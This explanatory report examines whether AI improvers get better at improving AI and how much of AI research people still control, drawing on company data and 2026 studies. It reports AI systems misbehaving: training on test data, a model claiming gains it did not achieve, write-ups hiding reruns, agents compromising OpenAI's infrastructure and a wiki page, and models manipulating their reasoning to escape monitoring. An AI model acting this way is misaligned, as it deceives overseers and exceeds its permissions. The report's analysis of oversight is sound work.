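In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared an updated improver with its predecessor on the same system. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, can create training data for a model, edit its harness or train its weights. A scheduler decides which of these to do and in what order. After each full cycle, called a *term*, a meta agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. One fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all these roles, so no stronger model supplies the improvement.

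The first term raised the model's average score by 10.9 points on four benchmarks, which cover command-line work, software repair, science questions and competition mathematics. The researchers then improved the resulting system twice, once with the original improver and once with the updated one, using equal budgets and sealed test tasks. The updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. It was ahead on every benchmark, with leads ranging from 1.6 points on the command-line tasks to 3.3 on the mathematics.

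Both branches then continued to a fifth term.

| Average gain in points | Original improver | Improver updated after each term |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1 (the same for both) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Only the second term is a matched comparison, because the two improvers worked on different systems from the third term on. The difference probably doesn't favor the updated improver, since its system was already better and so presumably harder to improve.

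However, the equal budgets cover only the cost of using the improver, because Tan and colleagues recorded the cost of updating it separately. The original improver might have closed the 2.3-point gap if it had also received the money spent on updates. Both branches, including the one with the original improver, could also revise how they diagnosed faults and proposed changes within a term, so the experiment mainly measures the value of rewriting the scheduler. The scores are averages over five runs, and the tables don't show how much the runs differed.

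The AIDE² researchers ran a similar comparison, which they call the *ignition test*. The system to be improved was AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of their main run. AIDE₄₇ rewrote itself in three runs, and Weco's human-built agent rewrote it in another three. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

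AIDE₄₇ did get close to its final grade sooner, after roughly 20 steps compared with 40 for the other arm. This could matter if both arms were approaching the highest grade the set-up allowed, because a better improver would then reach that grade sooner but not exceed it. With three runs in each arm, the difference could also be luck.

AIDE₄₇ was clearly the better research agent on some outside benchmarks. It scored 1,713 on a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 1,511 for the human-built agent, and its improvement to a weather-forecasting model was about twice as large. But it showed no clear advantage at rewriting a research agent, which is much the same kind of work.

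The test also used a demanding baseline, the agent that had produced AIDE₄₇. Weco would need this comparison to decide whether AIDE₄₇ should replace that agent. Testing whether AIDE₄₇ had become a better improver than its ancestor, AIDE₀, would require a separate comparison with AIDE₀ running the other arm.

### Real recursion can still fade

The earlier toy model counted how many further improvements each one made possible. The same arithmetic works for the size of the gains. If the first round gains *g* points and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total after *n* rounds is

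$$G_n = g + gr + gr^2 + \dots + gr^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \quad (r \neq 1).$$

When *r* is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of $g/(1-r)$. With a first gain of 5 points:

| *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 30.5 | 79.7 | None |

The MetaRSI-v1 results fit this pattern quite well. Between the first term and the fifth, *r* averaged about 0.5 with the original improver and 0.6 with the updated one. If those ratios continued, the totals would level off at about 22 and 27 points, so updating the improver would have raised the ceiling by about a quarter but left the process far from sustaining itself.

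The value of *r* alone can't show whether recursion is happening. A fixed improver usually has an *r* below 1 because it finds the easy gains first. But its *r* can exceed 1 for a while if, for example, its first edit repairs an error log, which then lets it find much larger faults. The relevant measure is how much *r*, or the gain itself, differs between the old improver and the new one.

The scale of the test also affects *r*. A system that starts at 40 per cent, gains 5 points in the first round and has an *r* of 1.1 would reach 100 per cent in the ninth round and could then gain no more. Tan and colleagues ran three terms on six leading models, which started at an average of 80.0 per cent on the command-line benchmark and gained an average of 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points.

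The shrinking room for improvement doesn't fully explain this, because each term also removed a smaller share of the remaining failures: about 37 per cent in the first, 22 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. The tasks left were presumably harder, and some may have been impossible to solve by changing the harness.

Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They argue that a loop can only amplify and rearrange abilities the model already has, and that everything else must come from outside, such as from a document, an experiment or a test result. This would explain a ceiling, but the comparison between improvers doesn't test it, because both improvers had access to the same kinds of outside information.

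### Agents that keep to their first plan

Gains may also fade because an agent keeps refining one approach after it has stopped helping. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied agents doing *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In each of the 1,338 attempts they analysed, an agent had ten hours and one processor to improve a model's score on a benchmark.

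The study separated changes in execution, such as adjusting a setting or fixing a bug, from changes in strategy, such as switching to another training method or source of data. The agents were competent at execution, and on average their models improved on every benchmark. But only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1 per cent) involved a change in strategy.

The agents' first plans depended more on the agent than on the task. In 71.9 per cent of cases, Claude Code started by training all the model's weights, whereas in 89.5 per cent of cases Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, started by training only a small number of weights. Agents rarely changed their approach, even on a mathematics benchmark where their scores stayed close to zero.

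Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a journal of past experiments, a library of skills and a second agent to diagnose its results. With these, Claude Code closed 75.1 per cent of the gap between the raw model and the finished version made by the model's developer, up from 48.6 per cent without them. But Claude Code adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On one benchmark, Claude Code's own journal showed that the current method had stopped helping, and it wrote code for a different method but never ran it.

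In the last experiment, the researchers copied a run partway through and gave both copies the same remaining budget. The copy that received a single human instruction to switch strategy did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points, than the one that continued on its own. The agent could therefore carry out a new strategy once a human had decided that it should switch.

This is a plausible reason for gains to shrink from round to round. An improver that gets better at carrying out its plan may work faster and make fewer mistakes, but the gains available from that plan will still run out. The controlled experiments used one small model as the target, so results may differ for other agents and targets.

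### How a comparison can mislead

Two improvers with the same time limit can use very different amounts of computing. In the post-training study, the agent with the journal and other aids had the same ten hours and processors as the agent without them, but it used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens. Some of its advantage may have come from this extra computing. Experimenters should therefore report results relative to each resource used, including those they did not hold fixed.

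An improver can win a comparison by gaining access to the test. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their controlled experiments because the newer models they tried, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, either gave highly variable results or contaminated the training data, for example by training on the test. An improver that does this may look far better than a predecessor that did not. Reusing the same sealed tasks to choose the winner in every generation causes a milder form of the problem, as reusing any held-out test does.

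Three runs in each arm are too few to give strong evidence, even if every run of the new improver beats every run of the old one. That would happen 1 time in 20 if the two improvers were equally good. Small differences need far more runs to detect. If final grades in the ignition test typically varied by 0.01 between runs of the same improver, it would take about 200 runs in each arm to clearly distinguish a difference of 0.002, like the one between the two arms, from noise. That many runs would be prohibitively expensive. Noise affects AIDE² twice, once when an agent searches for a solution and again when the outer loop grades the agent.

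An improver can get better at improving one kind of system and still fail to improve another. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine nearly matched Hyperagents on paper review and robot training, but when Zhang and colleagues transferred its agents to mathematics grading, the agents had an imp@50 of zero. The ignition test scored both arms on the same tasks that guided the search, and MetaRSI-v1 used the same four benchmarks in every term. An improver that beats its predecessor on such tasks should be compared with it again in a subject that neither has worked on.

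## Working out which parts of the loop people control

Evidence that an improver has got better doesn't show who controls the loop. A laboratory can build a better improver and still leave every important decision to people, or it can hand decisions to an improver that has not got better. Finding out who controls a loop therefore takes separate evidence, and the figures that companies announce most often are a poor guide.

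EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that three quarters of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from half the previous autumn. In October, Google found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated but that people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These figures are compatible because if an engineer describes a change in two sentences and Gemini writes 400 lines, AI has written the code and a person has steered the change.

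### Eight stages and four questions

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, proposes a way to track the automation of AI research (Ho, 2026). O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. OpenAI now sorts its agents' work using an Epoch taxonomy with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

These categories describe what work gets done, but an audit of control also has to separate the points at which someone can change the outcome. For that purpose, a more useful division of AI development has eight stages: choosing the goal, proposing ideas, writing code, allocating computing power, running experiments, writing the evaluator, accepting results and releasing the model. An auditor can ask the same four questions at each stage.

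- **Who proposes?** If an agent considers forty experiments and shows a researcher three, the researcher chooses among three. The agent has already made most of the selection.
- **Who decides?** This means whoever could have refused. Past refusals are better evidence than an organisation chart.
- **Can the decider see enough to judge?** That takes time, skill and access to the underlying work.
- **Can people undo the step?** An engineer can restore old code in minutes, but nobody can recover the computing power spent on a bad training run or recall model weights that strangers have downloaded.

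*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Gemini worked unattended for 11 hours, looking for ways to speed up Google's open-source toolkit for building agents. Engineers then reviewed its optimisations, shipped two and rejected four. The two they shipped cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40 per cent and the time to load the package from a cold start by 21 per cent.

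People chose the goal and decided which of Gemini's proposed changes to accept. The engineers had six optimisations to consider and nearly 17,000 automated tests to run, so they could plausibly see enough to judge the changes, and they could restore the old code if they were wrong. Their four rejections are good evidence that the review was more than a formality. They would have found it much harder to judge the changes if Gemini had produced 600 optimisations overnight.

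### Three degrees of loop closure

Chen and colleagues classify loops by who validates an improvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, an automatic signal such as a test result drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

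A single project can involve more than one degree of human control. While Gemini worked overnight, no one reviewed what it tried, but in the morning a person reviewed each change before it shipped. A laboratory can let agents tune training settings without review, audit a sample of its experiments, and have executives sign off on every release. It could truthfully say that it has "a human in the loop", but the phrase means little unless the laboratory also says which stages people review.

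For a human on the loop, the timing of the audit also matters. If a loop accepts 1,000 changes a day and people audit it weekly, it may accept up to 7,000 more changes after a bad one before anyone finds it. Removing the bad change may break later ones that depend on it.

Systems do not always move towards less human involvement. Chen and colleagues describe the shift from unaided self-correction to outside checks as a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

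### Who writes the code and runs the experiments

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

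The 80 per cent figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, not how much it controls, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review much of what Claude writes. But it does mean that most of the people approving code did not write it, so their ability to understand it matters more.

OpenAI reports how long its agents work rather than how much they write. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. This does not mean that agents do three quarters of the research, because several agents may run at once and an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

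OpenAI's figures on intervention are more informative about control. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In many long tasks, then, a person was still making decisions along the way. OpenAI did not rerun these tasks with nobody watching, so we don't know how many would have failed without help.

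Agents also make decisions that people used to make when they wrote instructions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Unless somebody intervened, Sol decided whatever the prompt left open, such as which data to use or when to stop.

### Who proposes the next step

In research, proposing the next step matters more than typing the code for it. Anthropic tested how well Claude models propose next steps, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was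 better.

Anthropic compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices at moments it had selected because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

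The two results together allow a rough estimate of how Claude would do if it made every decision. Let *d* be the share of all moments at which researchers go astray. If the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would win in

$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d)$$

of cases. This reaches one half only when *d* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to be going wrong at two moments in three before Claude's choices were better than theirs as often as not. Claude may still be very useful as a second opinion, provided that the researcher can tell which of its suggestions to follow. There is also some doubt about the judge, which knew how the researcher's path had turned out but had to imagine how the model's would have gone.

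Agents have done much better on a problem with a clear score. In work that Anthropic published in April 2026, they investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling was that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

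With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, for instance, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so in the audit's terms they controlled the goal and the evaluator, while agents controlled the ideas, the code and the experiments. The method transferred poorly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which shows how much depends on the goal and the evaluator. A loop can recover 97 per cent of a gap on small models with a method that may matter only for models of that size.

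In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test of invention. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a new post-training technique. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for its slower training and removing improvements that fell outside the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had.

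Agents can propose many experiments, and they can beat people on problems with a good scoring method, but they did not come close to matching the results of one good human idea. That finding comes from a single task, and newer models have since appeared. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not match the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training.

### Who accepts the results

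The models' write-ups in Owen and Bye's test were misleading, which matters to anyone who has to accept or reject research. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote at the time that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only briefly and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they were based on.

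A manager who read only the write-ups would have had the authority to reject the results but no good reason to. Owen and Bye had to go back to the submissions and transcripts. They conclude that people would need to check all of an AI's research carefully, which makes the AI less useful.

This problem also affects the evidence about control. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide which sessions count as successes. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge its agents' success. People designed these evaluators, and there may be no other practical way to grade so many sessions. However, a company that uses such figures to decide how much to delegate is letting AI influence that decision too, so it should have people regrade a sample of the sessions.

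### Who sets goals, allocates computing and releases models

OpenAI says people still choose its research direction and have the final say on scaling up or releasing a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share is weaker evidence that people control the planning than it looks, because agents could be doing a lot of the planning while writing little text for it. A plan might take one page and the code for it a thousand.

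The events of July 2026 are better evidence that people at OpenAI can stop training. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that training relied on, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause prevented further training under the old conditions but could not undo what the agents had already done, including the intrusion into Hugging Face.

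OpenAI could control which model its researchers trained, but a later restriction shows how hard it can be to control computing power as a whole. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Use by other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so by those figures the total dropped by only about 2 per cent.

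Agents also affect how much computing a task uses, since an agent that a researcher starts can launch subagents. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Someone presumably sets a budget, but within it an agent may be deciding how many copies of itself to run on a task.

None of these companies has published a complete audit, so the table combines evidence from all of them and describes the most advanced work in the industry rather than any one laboratory. The entries in the last column follow mostly from what each step involves.

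| Stage | Who proposes | Who decides | Can the decider see enough? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Mostly people | People | Usually, if they review it often | Yes, apart from the time lost |
| Proposing ideas | People and agents | People choose projects; agents choose many of the steps | Only for ideas that reach them | Yes |
| Writing code | Mostly agents | People, with help from AI reviewers | Less easily as the volume grows | Usually |
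| Allocating computing power | People; agents within a task | People set the limits | For totals, yes; for each use, less so | They can stop a run but not recover what it used |
| Running experiments | People and agents | Often agents, with people stepping in | Depends on logs and monitoring | Yes, unless the agent has acted outside the sandbox |
| Writing the evaluator | People, often using AI judges | People | Only if they check the judges' marks | Yes, but old results need marking again |
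| Accepting results | Agents write many of the reports | People | Not from the reports alone | Yes, until other work depends on them |
| Releasing the model | The company's staff | The company's leaders | Depends on the earlier stages | Partly: they can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded weights |

People make the decisions at most stages of the loop, but their control is limited mainly by what they can see. This matters most at release, because executives base their decision on test results and summaries that have already passed through several earlier stages.

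### Control in name and control in fact

A person controls a step *in name* if it cannot go ahead without their approval, and *in fact* if they would probably notice a bad proposal and could then stop it. A reviewer who approves 300 changes a day without opening them controls the step in name only. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, that reviewer may still count as a human in the loop because a person reviews each change, so anyone reporting a degree of closure also needs to give some evidence of how good the review is.

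A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the reviewers may be careless or the proposals may all be good. A laboratory can tell these apart by slipping known errors into the ordinary flow of work. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, they are probably missing about 40 per cent of similar errors. The consequences of refusing also matter. If a refusal delays a launch and the reviewer has to justify it to five managers, while an approval needs no explanation, reviewers may have little power to refuse in practice.

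**When review cannot keep pace.** Suppose five reviewers each have five hours a day for reviewing code, and a careful review takes half an hour. Together they can review 50 changes a day, which is enough for a team that produces 40. If agents raise the team's output to 120, the reviewers can let the queue grow by 70 changes a day, spend 12 and a half minutes on each change instead of 30, carefully review only about two changes in five, or have an AI do some of the reviewing. Only letting the queue grow preserves the old standard of review, but the team then loses most of the added speed because it can still approve at most 50 changes a day.

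As Anthropic's staff and agents produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. The company has also found that its employees now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Even at a constant share, though, twice as many changes means twice as many to reverse. More importantly, a firm reverses only the changes in which somebody notices a fault. If reviewers and users have less time to look, the number of faults could rise while the share of reversals stays the same.

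People can sometimes check an outcome without reading all the work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years, but could confirm from the error rate that the fixes had worked. This is a sensible use of a human on the loop, though the engineer could not tell from the error rate whether one of the fixes had opened a security hole.

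At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which matters because engineers soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

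An AI reviewer weakens people's control over the loop if they rely on it to catch faults it can't detect. Claude wrote most of the code that Claude now reviews, and a model that reviews code can share the blind spots of a model from the same family that wrote it. A laboratory could test for this by planting faults typical of Claude's code and comparing how many the AI reviewer and human reviewers each miss.

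An OpenAI researcher has 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day, so spending an hour a day checking on agents would leave under two and a half minutes for each hour of their work. No one can follow the agents' activity at that rate, so researchers have to depend on summaries, tests and automated monitors. The summaries may come from the same agents, and in Owen and Bye's test the agents' accounts left out the facts most damaging to them.

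People can check such summaries by reading the model's written reasoning, but Pachocki says that OpenAI is steadily losing its ability to rely on this. Models now reason while they communicate with people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between reasoning it leaves alone and output it trains. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how confident people are in monitoring.

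People may also lose the knowledge they need to judge the agents' work. In the spring of 2026, one Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several research teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents solve these problems faster, so the change is probably good for output. But engineers also learn where a system tends to fail by solving problems, and a reviewer without that experience is easier to fool.

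People outside the companies see even less. In September, Fortune reported evidence that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident. An outsider who used only company statements to fill in the audit would have missed it.

### Amdahl's law and the pressure on the remaining steps

Speeding up one part of a process makes the other parts matter more. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about programs in 1967, and it applies equally well to a laboratory.

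Let a project take 1 unit of time when people do everything. AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and AI's share now takes *p*/*s*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes 1 unit of time, and AI takes over 80 per cent of the work and does it ten times faster. The project now takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 units, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. The work left to people still takes 0.20 units however fast the AI gets, so the speedup can never exceed 5. That work used to take up 20 per cent of the project's time and now takes up 71 per cent (0.20 of 0.28).

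| Change | AI's share of the work | AI's speed | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10x | 3.6x |
| AI becomes ten times faster again | 80% | 100x | 4.8x |
| AI takes no time at all | 80% | Unlimited | 5.0x |
| AI takes over half of the people's work | 90% | 10x | 5.3x |
| AI takes over everything | 100% | 10x | 10.0x |

Giving AI half of the remaining human work speeds up the work more than making the AI infinitely fast. This creates pressure to reduce human control, even if nobody wants to weaken it. A manager who asks why a project is late will usually find that it is waiting for a person, and a competitor that skips the wait will finish sooner. The pressure grows as AI improves, because people then account for more of the delay.

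The cost of mistakes pushes the other way, but perhaps not hard enough. Suppose that half of the people's time in the example, 0.10 units, goes on review. Without review a project takes 0.18 units, but a share *q* of projects turn out to be faulty and somebody has to start them again. The average time per good project is then

$$\frac{0.18}{1-q}.$$

This stays below the original 0.28 until *q* reaches about 36 per cent, even if review would have caught every fault. A laboratory that cared only about speed would therefore stop reviewing even if a third of its projects then failed. The strongest case for review is in the last column of the audit. Redoing the work cannot fix some mistakes, and a reviewer's time is best spent on those.

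The law leaves several things out. It treats the amount of work as fixed, but AI can add to the work people do. If checking the AI's output takes another 0.10 units, the total rises to 0.38 and the speedup falls to about 2.6. Steps in research also overlap, so a slow review need not delay everything else. And people use some of the time they save to do work they would otherwise have skipped, which makes a laboratory more productive without making any given project faster.

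OpenAI points out that computing power, not just human work, limits the pace, and that it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If 0.12 of the 0.20 in the example is time spent waiting for experiments to run, handing all the human work to AI would raise the speedup from 3.6 to 4.8, not to 10. A laboratory should therefore check how much of a delay its reviewers cause before blaming them for it.

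### Will people go on choosing the direction?

Today, people control the choice of which problems to work on more firmly than any other stage of the loop. Whether they will keep that control is disputed, partly because some of the disagreement is about whether people choose better than AI systems, and some is about whether people should make the choice even if they don't.

Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data, and that getting past that limit might take a new idea about how to build AI. Pachocki gives a reason to expect this judgement to at least lag behind other abilities. Current training methods, he says, generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than ones that are hard to quantify. It may take years to find out that a choice of research direction was good, so training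 has very little feedback to use.

The direct tests mostly support this view so far. Models did poorly at screening research proposals in *SoundnessBench* and barely beat chance in *TASTE*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's marking guide for its own work, which includes planning research projects. Chen and colleagues also cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which agents' behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but the agents accumulate no knowledge of method, which makes up most of a research leader's judgement.

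Those who expect AI to take over this stage as well can point to how quickly it is improving. Anthropic notes that models once could not explain jokes, reason about other people's beliefs or solve linguistic riddles, and then learned to. The figure in its next-step test rose from 51 to 64 per cent in about five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. Epoch's results have changed too. In February 2026 Ho tried to automate his job and the models failed every task, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

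Anthropic also argues that brilliant choices matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

This argument depends on how much an experiment costs. If a trial costs $100, an agent with poor judgement can try fifty directions and keep the best, as long as it has a reliable evaluator. But if the trial is a full training run that ties up a laboratory's computers for months, someone has to choose a good direction before it starts. Judgement may therefore remain valuable longest in decisions about the most expensive experiments, unless agents find small experiments that predict the results of large ones.

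Progress could be fast even if people keep a lasting role. Anthropic considers a case in which Claude never develops good research taste, so people concentrate on setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 20. The Decoder reports the same passage as meaning that people make only a single-digit percentage of the *directional decisions*, which would mean AI already makes more than nine in ten. That is close to the opposite of Anthropic's account, in which people still set the direction.

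OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. On this view, people should set a laboratory's research direction even after AI becomes better than they are at predicting which projects will succeed, because people have to live with the results and may want something other than the fastest progress.

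That position is coherent but harder to maintain than it sounds. If an AI proposes next year's goals, predicts the outcome of each and is right more often than the committee that approves them, the committee will have less and less reason to disagree. After two years of approvals, nobody, including the committee's members, may know whether they are still judging the proposals. The members could find out by writing down their own choice before they read the AI's and explaining any change of mind afterwards. This would take a few hours a year, at the stage where human review is least burdensome and has the most influence.

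## Setting a threshold in company policy or law and measuring against it

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the same threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the announcement rests on progress Anthropic expects.

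People who set a threshold for recursive self-improvement in company policy or law have to decide what it should measure. It could measure what the AI can do, how fast AI is progressing, how much people still decide, or what the system is allowed to change.

### What a rule can measure

A threshold on ability might cover any model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. A laboratory can test for this before it releases a model, or even before its own staff use it, so the rule can take effect before the ability has changed anything. But the result depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model, and a test stops being informative once models score close to the maximum. By August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's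 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A threshold on ability can also miss a laboratory that speeds up by running a huge number of copies of a model that falls just short.

A threshold on the pace of AI progress detects acceleration from any source, including sources nobody thought to test for. Checking it requires a measure of capability that stays comparable for years, a baseline period, and a way to separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring or extra computing power. The threshold also reveals a change late. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 12 points a year on some index, and then the pace doubles. After three months the newest model is only 3 points above the old trend, which could be chance if each score is uncertain by about 3 points. The gap takes nine months to reach 9 points, and the laboratory works at the new pace throughout. A company can act sooner by relying on forecasts,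 but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores.

A rule can instead cover human decisions, for example by requiring a person to approve each new training run. Such a rule would catch a slow laboratory that had handed everything over to its agents, but not a fast one where people still approved every step. An inspector can read the approval records, but also needs evidence that the reviewers would notice a bad proposal.

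The remaining option is to restrict permissions, perhaps by forbidding any system to edit the tests used to evaluate its successor. An inspector can check compliance from access settings and logs, or ask the laboratory to have an agent attempt the forbidden edit. The rule wouldn't limit how fast a loop could run inside a fixed sandbox. A laboratory could also evade it by having an engineer paste in whatever test an agent suggested.

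### What the companies have chosen

The leading companies' policies mostly define thresholds by AI's abilities and the pace of progress. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had one threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress. The policy was built on graded safety levels. Under an earlier version, a model that had passed a threshold needed the matching safeguards before Anthropic could deploy it.

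Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. The new threshold for AI research covered AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

The two readings are far apart. A simple model used by Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, shows why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

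$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight, so multiplying the labour by some factor speeds up algorithmic progress only by the square root of that factor.

Suppose compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of research labour. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, algorithms improve about 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress is (1 + 1.41) ÷ 2 = 1.21 times as fast. To double overall progress while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which would take nine times the labour. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold with overall progress only about a fifth faster if the threshold refers to researchers' productivity,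 but would need AI to make its researchers nine times as productive if it refers to overall progress.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, uses the more demanding reading. By Cotra's paraphrase, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
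2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. It publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and says it aims to have credible outside parties review them.

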